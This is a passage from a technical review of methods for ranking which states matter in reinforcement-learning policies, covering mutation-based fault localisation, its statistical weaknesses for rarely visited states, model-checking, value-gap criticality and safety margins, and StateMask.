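1. They make runs at a low mutation rate and at a high one. From failed runs at the low rate, they record the few states in which the agent took the default action. From successful runs at the high rate, they record the few in which it kept the policy's action. The first kind of set may contain decisions whose removal caused the failure, and the second may contain decisions that were enough for success.
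2. They give each state in a set a weight based on the reward. If $R$ is the set's average reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight is $R^2$ for a set from the high-rate runs and $R^2 - 1$ for a set from the low-rate runs. States outside the set get 0.
3. They reduce the weights of states that occur in many sets.
4. They apply principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in a set of data. Each component gives every state a coefficient. The states with the largest coefficients, ignoring the sign, form a cluster.
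5. For each cluster, they run a pruned policy that keeps the policy's action only in that cluster. The cluster whose policy earns the most reward ranks first.

For example, a high-rate set with a rescaled reward of 0.9 gives its states a weight of 0.81, and a low-rate set with a rescaled reward of 0.2 gives its states a weight of −0.96. Both weights are far from zero, as they should be for states that seem important for either reason.

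The third step adapts a technique from text search, which gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. If $n$ sets contain a state, its weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\log_\delta(n + \delta)}$$

where the tester chooses $\delta$. With $\delta = 10$, a state in 90 sets has its weight halved. The usual text-search formula could reduce the weight of a very common word to zero, which Levin and Chockler considered too severe for states.

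Ignoring the signs in the fourth step could group states that don't belong together. When an agent can succeed by either of two routes, successful sets tend to contain the decisions for one route or the other, so one route's decisions may have positive coefficients and the other's negative ones. The method would then put both groups of decisions in one cluster, even though the agent needs only one of the routes.

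Levin and Chockler made three versions of the ranking, one from the high-rate sets, one from the low-rate sets and one from both. They highlight Bowling and Krull, the two Atari games that suited the method best among those they tried. In both games, all three versions recovered the reward with a clearly smaller share of states than SBFL did.

Ranking by clusters had mixed results against ranking by visits. In Bowling, visits did better when Levin and Chockler counted states. When they counted steps, the low-rate version of clusters roughly matched visits and was first to reach 80 per cent of the reward, but visits was first to reach 95 per cent. Ranking by visits can therefore do well even on steps, where it is usually weak. In Krull, the high-rate version of clusters was about level with visits on states and beat every other method on steps.

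Levin and Chockler think Krull has groups of decisions that are not especially frequent or important individually but have a large effect together. This would fit Pouget and colleagues' results, where recovering 90 per cent of the reward in Krull required 75 per cent of the states. But in many other Atari games, clustering beat either SBFL or visits but lost to the other. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods to find a good pruned policy.

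The comparison also favors clustering because the fifth step orders the clusters by how well pruned policies perform, which is what the final test measures. SBFL predicts this performance from mutant executions. Clustering might therefore do better because it searches for pruned policies more effectively, even if it is no better at identifying which individual decisions matter.

### Recent tests of importance scores

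Two studies from 2026 test related scores without building pruned policies. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) scores each state in simulated robot tasks, such as stacking cubes and turning a tap, by estimating how much harm a small, deliberately chosen change to the robot's action would do there. The test disturbs the robot only at the highest-scoring steps and compares the damage with that from disturbing the same share of steps at random. Keeping the shares equal means a score can't look better just because it selects more steps.

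Disturbances chosen by a trained adversary lowered the success rate at least twice as much at high-scoring steps as at random ones. Random disturbances of the same maximum size had little effect, even at high-scoring steps. A ranking that uses random actions as its default could therefore give a low score to a state where one particular mistake would be disastrous.

The other study, *VoxelSBFL*, applies SBFL to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) divide the space around the robot into small cubes, called voxels, and count a voxel as executed if the tip of the robot's arm passes through it. They collected 96,000 simulated attempts by four models to pick up an object, and scored the voxels with 34 SBFL formulas.

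Kanwal and colleagues then used the scores to predict which of a separate set of attempts would fail, rating each attempt by the most suspicious voxel on its path. They judged the predictions by the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher rating than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two best formulas averaged 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative, which measured how unsteadily the robot moved. This is a useful improvement, but the predictions are still far from reliable. The order of the formulas changed with voxel size, and the scores worked less well on a different task.

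These results come from complete, unaltered attempts, so they show only that failures are more common when the arm passes through certain places. The arm may go there because the object is in an awkward position, in which case the movement there does not cause the failure. Pouget and colleagues used random mutations to try to separate these explanations. Kanwal and colleagues accordingly claim to predict failures, not to locate their causes.

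They give no score to a voxel that no recorded attempt visited, because there is no evidence about it and a number would be misleading. Pouget and colleagues instead give unvisited states the lowest score.

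## How far a score can be trusted for a rarely visited state

Mutant executions visit states that the policy does not normally encounter, so Pouget and colleagues say they are "even able to rank states that are out of distribution". Every state that a run reaches gets a score, but the score may be inaccurate because few runs reached the state, or misleading because the formula measures something other than the effect of the decision. Pouget and colleagues do not calculate how large these errors are. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, apply standard statistics to its settings and to simple examples.

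### Few tests of the default action

To measure how much a decision matters, we need runs in which the agent took the default action in that state. If a share $q$ of $N$ runs reach the state, the expected number of such runs is $\mu q N$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate. The Atari experiments used 1,000 runs and a mutation rate of 0.2, so a state that 1 per cent of runs reach gets 10 visits and 2 tests of the default action on average. About one such state in seven gets no test, and more than a quarter get exactly one.

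A consistent result from only a few runs is weak evidence. If all eight runs with the default action fail, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate has a lower bound of 63 per cent. If there are only two runs and both fail, the lower bound is 16 per cent.

Most of the scoring formulas do not account for this uncertainty. The rare state used earlier to compare the formulas had 40 visits. If we divide all its counts by four, its Ochiai, Tarantula and Zoltar scores stay the same, although the evidence is much weaker. The table gives the difference between the two failure rates in percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions.

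| State | Failed with default action | Failed with policy's action | Difference | Interval | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 900 visits | 72 of 180 | 288 of 720 | 0 | −8 to 8 | 0.28 |
| Rare, 40 visits | 8 of 8 | 12 of 32 | 62.5 | 26 to 77 | 0.63 |
| Rare, 10 visits | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 62.5 | −11 to 86 | 0.63 |

Suppose the choice of action in the state with 10 visits made no difference, and five of the runs failed for other reasons. The chance that both runs with the default action were among those five would be 22 per cent. For the state with 40 visits, the corresponding chance is 0.16 per cent.

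In a long ranking, this kind of luck affects many states. A ranking might include 1,000 states where the choice of action makes no difference and 40 per cent of runs fail. If each state has two runs with the default action and eight with the policy's action, both default runs would fail in about 160 states, and Tarantula would give nearly all of them its highest score, 1. Both default runs would pass in another 360, and nearly all of those would get the lowest score, 0. About half of these unimportant states would therefore end up at the very top or bottom of the list.

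Fault localisation scores in ordinary software are also imprecise when failures are rare. *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2019) studied 395 faulty versions of six Java programs whose tests produced only two to four failures per version on average. It estimated the share of tests executing a given line that fail. The coefficient of variation of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by its mean) averaged between 55 and 87 per cent, depending on the program. A failure rate estimated from two default runs in a state is just as imprecise. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the coefficient is 87 per cent with two runs and 9 per cent with 180, the number in the common state.

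When precision was low, a programmer would generally have to read more code before finding the fault. The researchers also enlarged 40 sets of tests by merging pairs of them. The amount of code to read fell in several cases, rose in five, and stayed the same in the rest, which is only modest support for the idea that more tests help.

Balancing passes and failures across all the mutant executions does not solve the problem for a rare state, because the state may still have only two default runs. If 1 per cent of runs reach a state, getting eight default runs for it takes 4,000 runs on average. For the room that the agent enters in 1 run out of 100,000, it takes 4 million runs, which would take 83 days at half an hour per 1,000 runs, roughly the speed of the Atari experiments.

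### Why the random draw makes the comparison fair

More runs reduce chance errors, but they would not correct for systematic differences between runs with the default action and the others. For example, if agents took the default action mainly when they were already in trouble, the action would look harmful however many runs we made. We prevent this by choosing at random, when the agent arrives in the state, whether it takes the default action, as in a randomised trial.

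We can therefore estimate the effect of the default action by subtracting one failure rate from the other. If $a_{ef}$ and $a_{ep}$ again count failing and passing runs with the default action, the estimate is

$$\Delta = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{ep}} - \frac{a_{nf}}{a_{nf}+a_{np}}$$

Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) state in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* that when an investigator assigns treatments at random, the difference between the group averages estimates the average causal effect. For a rare state, $\Delta$ has a wide margin of error, but it is not biased towards overstating or understating the decision's importance.

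Ordinary fault localisation lacks this advantage. Confounding can make a harmless line look suspicious, for example when a faulty line controls whether it runs. *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* (Baah, 2012) concludes that the usual formulas find the parts of a program most associated with failures, not their causes.

Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, proposed a correction based on a separate regression for each line of code. Abou Assi, Trad and Masri (2017), in *ACDC*, write it as

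$$Y = \alpha + \tau T + \beta C + \varepsilon$$

For each test, $Y$ is 1 if the test failed, $T$ is 1 if it executed the line, and $C$ is 1 if it executed the statement that decides whether the line runs. $\varepsilon$ is random error. The line's suspiciousness score is the coefficient $\tau$, which estimates how much executing the line raises the chance of failure after controlling for $C$.

This correction assumes that executing a faulty line always causes a failure and that the controlling statement is the only source of confounding. Abou Assi and colleagues point out that either assumption may be false. In a test on 168 faulty versions of nine programs, the correction still found faults significantly better than the existing formulas.

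Küçük and colleagues show the effect of such an adjustment on a real fault in Google's Closure compiler. A programmer had written "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and only 2 of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty comparison the same score as 23 other items and placed it 17th. Their method, which predicts how each run would have turned out if a value had been different, placed it fifth. When they scored a correct comparison that depended on the faulty one without adjusting for that dependence, its score rose from 0.001 to 0.01 and it ranked above the faulty one.

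The review *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) found 16 papers that applied this kind of causal analysis to fault localisation. Fourteen directly extended the work of Baah and colleagues, and ten came from one group of co-authors, so they provide less independent evidence than 16 unrelated papers would.

The random draw makes this correction unnecessary for mutant executions, but in a small sample the two groups can still differ by chance. *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization* (Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, 2011) addresses two related problems in software tests. It matches similar tests because those that execute a line may differ in other ways from those that don't, and it estimates the missing effect when one of the two groups is missing. A tester could try the same for a rare state by using results from similar states, but it is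 hard to know which states are similar for a policy that is already outside its usual surroundings.

### How danger distorts the scores

The random draw allows a fair comparison of failure rates, but Ochiai does not make that comparison. Küçük and colleagues' 2019 paper rewrites the formula in terms of probabilities. For a state in a mutant execution, this gives

$$\text{Ochiai} \approx \sqrt{\Pr(\text{default} \mid \text{failure}) \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{default})}$$

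Suppose the choice of action makes no difference, and a share $f$ of the runs that visit the state fail. The default action then appears in failing runs as often as in any others, so the first probability is $\mu$. Runs with the default action fail as often as any others, so the second is $f$. The score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\mu f}$$

With a mutation rate of 0.2, this value is 0.28 if 40 per cent of runs fail and 0.42 if 90 per cent fail. For the square in the board's sixth column where every run fails, it is 0.45.

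The next table compares two states where the choice of action doesn't affect the failure rate with one where the default action triples it. All three have 900 visits and a mutation rate of 0.2, and the number of failures in each group equals its expected value.

| State | Fails with default | Fails with policy | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, moderate danger | 40% | 40% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | −36 |
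| No effect, high danger | 90% | 90% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 144 |
| Real effect, low danger | 30% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.00003 | −72 |

Only Tarantula gives the top rank to the state where the decision affects the outcome. The other three formulas rank the dangerous state first, although the decision there makes no difference. This is a serious problem for unfamiliar states, because agents often reach them after something has gone wrong, and many policies fail much more often there than in familiar ones. A rare state could rank high just because agents that reach it usually fail.

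The direction of the bias depends on how the tester corrects the written definition of "executed". These scores count runs with the default action as executed. If the tester swaps passes with failures instead, the Ochiai score of a decision that makes no difference becomes $\sqrt{(1-\mu)(1-f)}$. This is 0.69 for the moderately dangerous state and 0.28 for the highly dangerous one, so unimportant decisions now rank lower in more dangerous states.

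Tarantula avoids this bias but gives more weight to large ratios than to large differences. The score is 0.81 when the default action raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 2 per cent, but only 0.72 when it raises the rate from 10 to 30 per cent.

*Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (Liblit, Naik and colleagues, 2005) describes a simple way to account for danger that already exists when ordinary software reaches a given point. In one example, a program checks whether a pointer, which should hold the address of some data, is empty. If it is, the program sets a variable $x$ to zero and then crashes when it tries to use the pointer. Every run in which $x$ is zero at that point crashes, but setting $x$ to zero does no harm because the program was "already doomed" when it got there.

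They therefore take the failure rate of runs in which a condition was true and subtract the failure rate of all runs that checked the condition. For the condition that $x$ is zero, both rates are 100 per cent, so the score is zero. Applied to mutant executions, their formula gives $(1-\mu)\Delta$, which produces the same ranking as the difference in failure rates when the mutation rate is fixed.

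### Runs that contain other mutations

The difference in failure rates fairly measures what happens in mutant executions, but these runs may include further default actions after the agent leaves the state. The result therefore applies to a repeatedly disturbed policy. The decision in that state may matter more or less when the policy acts without further interference.

Suppose a driving agent normally brakes early for a junction. If it misses that chance but the policy acts normally afterwards, it brakes hard in the next state and still stops in time, so the miss is harmless. But at a mutation rate of 0.2, the agent also misses its second chance in 20 per cent of the runs in which it missed the first, and the car crashes. The early decision therefore gets a difference of 20 percentage points in crash rate.

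Later mutations can also hide the importance of a decision. Suppose the default action in a state always leads to failure, while the policy's action always succeeds if nothing else goes wrong. The agent then has to pass through 20 more states, each with a 10 per cent chance of a mutation that ruins the run. With the policy's action, $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, of runs would succeed. The measured difference therefore falls from 100 to 12 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably with a handful of runs.

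Discarding every run with a later mutation would introduce a new bias. A run that fails right after the default action visits few more states, so it has a good chance of containing no later mutations. A run that continues through 20 more states has only about a 1 per cent chance. Discarding would therefore remove most of the successful runs and make it hard to compare the default action fairly with the policy's.

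McNamee and Chockler's causal measure changes only one action, so it excludes later mutations. But it is defined from the beginning of the run, so it gives no score to a state that the policy never reaches from there on its own. For an out-of-distribution state, the comparison has to begin in that state.

### Low importance and good behaviour

Even a precise importance estimate does not show how well the policy behaves in a state, because the same difference in failure rates can occur in very different situations.

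| Fails with default | Fails with policy | Difference | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80 | The decision matters and the policy handles it well |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | Both actions are fairly safe |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | The state is hopeless, or both actions are bad |
| 10% | 90% | −80 | The policy makes a bad decision |

Someone looking for dangerous behaviour would want to see both states with a 90 per cent failure rate under the policy, but neither would be near the top of a ranking by $\Delta$ because neither has a high positive difference. A policy that had learned nothing useful about an unfamiliar region could have low importance scores throughout it, because its choices there would be no better than the default.

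The policy's own failure rate would identify these states, but it wouldn't show whether the policy could have done better. To judge that, a tester needs a successful run from the same state. Lan and colleagues had such runs because they took their test states from other agents' successes. Without one, the tester could try every available action, followed by a stronger policy if one exists. Trying one different action and then returning to the same policy may not be enough, as on the bottom square of the board's fifth column.

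### Missing states and mixed groups

States that no run reached get the lowest score, which is 0 with Tarantula. Some of the policy's worst decisions also score 0, so the bottom of the list can mix them with untested states.

Failing to see a state in 1,000 runs does not show that mutant executions almost never reach it. If they reach a state in 1 run out of 1,000 on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not appear in a sample of 1,000 runs. When a state does not appear in the sample, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that mutant executions reach it in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. The agent might reach it much more often after a different kind of disturbance, such as a blocked corridor or a gust of wind.

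Abstraction can also hide missing evidence. Suppose a group contains a familiar state, where the choice of action makes no difference, and an unfamiliar one, where the default action always fails and the policy's action always succeeds. If 95 per cent of the runs that enter the group meet only the familiar state, the policy's action raises the group's success rate by only 5 percentage points over the default. Because the group as a whole is visited often, the ranking doesn't show that one of its states is rare.

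A tester can look for such mixtures by checking how the agent reached the group. If results differ greatly between runs with no earlier mutations and runs that had already left the usual route, the group may need splitting. The tester would have to compare actions within each set of runs separately, since the two sets differ in other ways.

### Why pruning says little about rare states

The pruning experiments measure the average reward of runs from the usual start, so a rarely visited state has almost no influence on the result. If a pruned policy enters a state in 1 run out of 1,000, the state has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the 50 test runs that Pouget and colleagues made for each Atari game. Even if misranking the state made the agent lose all its reward in every run that reached it, the long-run average would fall by only about 0.1 per cent.

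Many rare states together can have a large effect on reward, as in Boxing, where most of the states the agent visited had no rank. But a drop in reward doesn't show which of these states the ranking misjudged. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the states that a pruned policy drops, and in Demon Attack those were four-fifths of the ranked states.

Pruned policies tend to visit fewer unfamiliar states as the tester restores more of the original decisions. When a pruned policy earns about 90 per cent of the original reward, its performance depends largely on states that the trained policy already visits. These experiments therefore support the ranking of common decisions much better than the claim about out-of-distribution states.

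### Testing rare states directly

If the simulator can save a state and return to it, restarting from a rare state is more efficient than waiting for mutant executions to reach it. For a state that 1 per cent of runs reach, testing the default action 100 times takes about 50,000 mutant executions at a mutation rate of 0.2. Restarting from the saved state takes 200 runs, 100 with the default action and 100 with the policy's action.

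1. Make mutant executions and save the complete state of the simulator when a run reaches a rare state. If the policy has a memory, save that too.
2. Restart from the saved state, using the default action in half the runs and the policy's action in the other half.
3. Let the policy make all later decisions without mutations.
4. Compare the two failure rates, then repeat the test from several other saved states in the same group.

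With 100 runs of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends at most about 14 percentage points either way. If the environment, the policy and the default action are deterministic, every repeat gives the same result, so one run of each kind is enough. The remaining runs are then better used to test more saved states.

Restarts also test the ranking better than pruning does. The tester can choose rare states with similar numbers of visits from the top and bottom of the list, then check whether the default action does more harm in the high-ranked ones. This check needs new runs, because if the tester reuses the runs that produced the ranking, the scores of states that ranked high by luck will look correct.

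This approach needs a simulator that can restore a state exactly, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. Without restarts, the tester can still calculate intervals for the existing results. Liblit and colleagues keep a condition only if the 95 per cent interval for its score lies entirely above zero. A similar rule would keep the state with 40 visits in the first table and drop the one with 10.

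Dropping a state makes sense when an engineer wants a short list of likely bugs, but in a ranking of unfamiliar states it could make a state with little data look unimportant. The common state's interval of −8 to 8 points shows that the decision there has at most a small effect, whereas the rare state's interval of −11 to 86 is consistent with either no effect or a very large one. A useful ranking would therefore list each state's number of visits and default runs, both failure rates and the interval, and would leave the score blank where the runs provide no comparison.

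## Other ways to rank states, and whether they cover rare ones

Mutant executions give unreliable scores to rare states mainly because few runs reach them. A tester who has a model of the environment can calculate the importance of every state without needing runs that reach it. Other methods estimate importance from the policy's value estimates, measure what happens when the agent acts at random for a while, or train a second network to find decisions that don't matter.

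### Calculating importance from a model

Pranger and colleagues start from a finite model that lists every state and gives the probability of each result of each action. They also need a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and a safety requirement, such as a probability of at least 0.95 that a drone stays within its boundaries without hitting a building.

Model-checking software then calculates two probabilities for each state $s$. The best case, $e_{opt}(s)$, is the highest chance of staying safe that any policy could achieve from there. The worst case, $e_{pes}(s)$, is the lowest. The importance of the state is

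$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,\,a'}\big(e_{opt}(s,a) - e_{opt}(s,a')\big)$$

where $e_{opt}(s,a)$ is the chance of staying safe if the agent takes action $a$ and then makes the best possible decisions. A state is important if one action leaves a good chance of safety and another destroys it.

We can apply the formula to the board by making reaching the goal the requirement. Seven squares then have an importance of 1, three in the sixth column and four in the fifth. From each, the agent can still reach the goal, but one wrong move would make that impossible. Every other square has an importance of 0, including the unreachable corners, where the agent would have plenty of time to correct a mistake.

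The bottom square of the fifth column is one of the seven, although repeating the previous action and changing a single move both made it look unimportant. The model-based formula identifies this square because it assumes the agent will make the best second move.

The ranking decides where to test the policy, in a loop:

1. Calculate the best and worst case for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its worst case meets the requirement, and as unsafe if its best case does not.
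3. Stop if the two cases are close enough in every state.
4. Otherwise, rank the states and look up the policy's action in the highest-ranked ones.
5. Remove the other actions in those states from the model and start again.

### Three states worked by hand

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can turn left onto a ramp or right onto a level track. On the ramp, it always gets home if it drives slowly but only 20 per cent of the time if it drives fast. On the track, it gets home 90 per cent of the time if it drives slowly and 80 per cent if it drives fast. The robot must have at least a 75 per cent chance of getting home. The tester looks up one state at a time and stops when the best-case and worst-case chances differ by less than 15 percentage points in every state.

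Each cell gives the best case, the worst case and the importance.

| | Ramp | Track | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 / 0.2 / **0.8** | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 1 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| After looking up the ramp | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.2 / **0.7** |
| After looking up the junction | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0 |

The ramp ranks first, and the tester finds that the policy drives fast there. The ramp's best case falls to 0.2, so the ramp is unsafe. Turning left at the junction now gives at most a 20 per cent chance of getting home, while turning right still gives up to 90 per cent, so the junction's importance rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

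The tester looks there next and finds that the policy turns right. The worst case at the junction is now 0.8, which meets the requirement. The tester doesn't need to look up what the policy does on the track, because either speed is safe enough.

This policy never drives onto the ramp from the junction, so ordinary runs would not reveal the fault. The method found the fault with its first lookup, then moved to the state that leads to the ramp. Pranger and colleagues explain that in a larger model, the known unsafe region grows backwards from a hazard in the same way.

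### What the calculation guarantees

The worst case assumes the most harmful action in every state the tester hasn't looked up. If the worst case meets the requirement, the real policy must meet it too, whether or not it ever visits those states. Each lookup can only narrow the gap between the best and worst cases. The two cases are equal once the tester has looked up every state, so the loop always ends.

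The guarantee applies only to the model. If the real track is more slippery than the modelled one, the robot may be unsafe in a state that the calculation marked safe. Rare states are a particular concern when people build the model from recorded runs, because the recordings contain the least information about them. The ranking also ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state, so a tester may spend time on states that no realistic disturbance would produce.

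Pranger and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with slippery tiles around a patch of lava. The grid has 196 states, one for each combination of 49 cells and four directions the agent can face. One policy had always started from the same place in training. After 33 lookups, the method had classified 145 of its states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. Choosing lookups at random with the same model required looking up nearly all 196 states. A second policy, trained from random starts, was safe wherever safety was possible. One policy of each kind is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the benefits of varied starts in Amidar and Humanoid.

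Training from random starts did not always prevent mistakes. On a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. Of two policies trained from random starts, one was optimal everywhere and the other made wrong choices at several crossings. Running the faulty policy from random states, with a budget of 2,000 decisions, found only about 13 states from which it failed.

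A larger test used 25,517 states of a drone flying between buildings in the wind, with one policy for each of five noise levels. The table compares the total time when lookups followed the ranking with the total time when they were in random order. The last column shows the number of states where the policy was unsafe but could have been safe.

| Noise level | Ranked order | Random order | Avoidably unsafe states |
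|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 s | 1,793 s | 0 |
| 0.25 | 320 s | 2,227 s | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s | 15 |
| 1.0 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s | 775 |

The ranking saved time in every case, but the speedup fell from nearly sevenfold to less than twofold. Plain random testing of the policy at noise level 0.75 produced an average of 613 failed runs. Only 15 states were avoidably unsafe, so most of those failures probably came from states that no policy could make safe, or from chance failures within the permitted 5 per cent. Testers can use the model to tell these cases apart.

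### Testing only part of each group

The Atari game Skiing has about 2.2 million states even when the model includes only the skier's position, tilt and speed. Testing every important state would take too long, so Pranger and colleagues grouped states with an importance above 0.8 and tested a random fifth of each group. They tested each state by running the policy from it for a number of steps. They marked a whole group as unsafe if any tested state in it failed, and as safe otherwise.

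Grouping the states, with an average of 25 per group, cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. The total time fell less, from 127 to about 86 minutes, because the software still had to calculate the best and worst cases. The skier avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle. Larger groups made the procedure slower because each failure counted against more states and led to more testing around them.

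But a group can pass while containing unsafe states, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe and the tester checks five at random, the chance of missing it is 80 per cent. If five are unsafe, the chance of missing them all is still 29 per cent. Grouping works best when the policy behaves similarly in similar states. The Go programs' failures on slightly different rings show how hard it is to judge which states are similar.

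### Reading importance from the policy's own estimates

Many policies have a network that estimates the value of each action, $Q(s,a)$. A wide gap between these estimates suggests that the choice matters. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods based on this idea. Huang and colleagues (2018) call a state critical if the gap is large, or if the policy strongly favours one action. HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir (2018), is similar but selects a varied set of video clips for people to watch.

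There is more than one way to measure the gap. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute to Huang and colleagues the difference between the highest value and the average. For one of their own agents, they use the difference between the highest value and the lowest:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

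If three actions have values of 10, 9 and 2, the highest value is 3 above the average and 8 above the lowest. If the values are 10, 2 and 2, the differences are 5.3 and 8. The difference from the average is the expected loss from taking a random action, so it is larger in the second state, where two of the three actions are bad. The difference from the lowest value measures only the loss from the worst action.

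*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the variance of the action values instead. It also discusses weighting each action by how often the policy would take it, so a state's importance can change as the agent improves.

Ranking states by the variance of rewards across actions can put them in the wrong order. Grushin and colleagues give an example with 21 actions, where the policy's choice earns 100 points and every other action loses 100. A random action then scores about 190 points less than the policy's choice on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the rewards instead run evenly from −100 to 100, the average difference is only 100 points, but the variance is 3,667.

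### Why thin training makes value gaps unreliable

A network learns action values from experience, and it has little experience of states that were rare in training. Suppose that six actions are equally good, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about $2.5\sigma$ on average. This gap is about 0.25 in a familiar state where $\sigma$ is 0.1, but about 5 in an unfamiliar state where $\sigma$ is 2. Ranking states by this gap would place the unfamiliar state above a familiar one where the wrong action really loses 4 points.

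A network's errors on different actions are not usually independent. If it overestimates every action by the same amount, the gap between their values is still correct, so gaps could have been correct in Amidar even though the predictions were inflated. But a network can also make the gap too small by giving similar values to actions with very different results, as KataGo's may have done in the moves before it lost a ring. We can't tell from the gap alone whether it is too large or too small.

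Value gaps can be wrong even for strong agents in ordinary runs. Grushin and colleagues studied an agent that won Pong by an average of more than 20 points out of a possible 21, but its network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations.

These methods are very fast because a tester can calculate a value gap for any state without altering a run. However, HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-states method choose from recordings of the agent's usual behaviour, so they don't select states that the agent never enters. A tester could apply the same formulas to states from mutant executions, but the value estimates would be least reliable for those states.

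### Acting at random for several steps

Grushin and colleagues use value gaps only as a quick substitute for something they can measure in a simulator. Their measure, true criticality, is the reward that an agent loses if it takes $n$ random actions in a row and then returns to its policy. If $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, then

$$c(t, n; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

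where $\pi'(t,n)$ acts at random from step $t$ to step $t+n-1$ and follows the policy otherwise. To estimate it, they do the following.

1. They run the policy up to step $t$ and save the simulator's state.
2. They let the policy continue and record the reward.
3. They return to the saved state many times, each time taking $n$ random actions before letting the policy continue.
4. They subtract the average reward of the disturbed runs from the reward of the undisturbed one.

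They stopped each run after 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards would change the result by only about 1 per cent. They made at least 10 disturbed runs for each step tested and continued until the estimated error was small enough.

This resembles the restart test for rare states, except that a block of random actions replaces a single default action. A block can reveal combinations of actions that a single change would miss. If the straight-line policy starts on the bottom square of the board's fifth column, the criticality of that state without discounting is 0 for one random action. For two, it is −1/9, because the agent has a one in nine chance of moving diagonally up both times and winning. The negative score means that acting at random is better there than following the policy.

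The block of random actions also sends the agent into unfamiliar states. In Pong, one agent sometimes became "confused" and lost a second point after the random actions had ended. Sixteen random actions could do more damage than 32. The criticality score includes this later harm but assigns it to the step where the random actions began, so the unfamiliar states that follow don't get their own scores.

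### From criticality to safety margins

True criticality is too slow to calculate while an agent is running. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week to collect the data for two games and two agents per game, so they used the data to interpret value gaps, which the network can supply immediately.

They took one step from each of 1,000 runs and measured both its gap and its true criticality for blocks of 1 to 32 random actions. They chose half the steps at random and the other half to cover a wide range of gaps. For each size of gap, they estimated a limit that 95 per cent of the true criticalities should fall below. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this limit stays within the loss the user will accept.

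In Beamrider, a shooting game, they compared margins just before the agent died with the average margin over the whole game. The agents were trained with different algorithms, APE-X and A3C.

| Agent | Acceptable loss | Average margin | Margin one step before death |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.53 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 2.00 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 2.48 |

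The A3C agent's gap was among the highest 5 per cent of all values just before 47 per cent of its deaths. Grushin and colleagues therefore suggest that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. But APE-X's gap was that high before only 22 per cent of its deaths, and nobody tested whether a supervisor could save the agent with one step left.

In a check on 200 steps the researchers had set aside, the 95 per cent limits held between 93 and 100 per cent of the time. Those steps came from the same kind of ordinary run as the rest of the data, so the check doesn't show that the limits would hold in unfamiliar states. When setting the limits, the researchers also discarded the 5 per cent of steps with the highest gaps because those values were too sparse.

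A more basic problem is that true criticality can be low when the policy acts badly. If the policy is about to lose anyway, random actions can't make the outcome much worse. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the value gap can still be high, because the network has learned that actions matter in similar situations. The low margins before death in Beamrider support this argument. The argument is much less convincing for an unfamiliar state, because the network may never have trained on anything similar.

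### Training a network to find unimportant steps

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent should follow its policy or take a random action instead. The mask sees the state and outputs 0 to keep the policy's action or 1 to replace it. Its training aims to replace actions without changing the agent's average reward:

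$$\text{minimise } \big|\eta(\text{masked policy}) - \eta(\text{policy})\big|$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward. The importance of a state is the probability that the trained mask keeps the policy's action there.

Across ten games and control tasks, the masked agents' average reward differed from the original by 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. This is weak evidence by itself, because a mask that never replaced an action would preserve the reward exactly. To prevent this, the full method includes a term that encourages replacements, but Cheng and colleagues set its weight to zero in five of the ten tasks.

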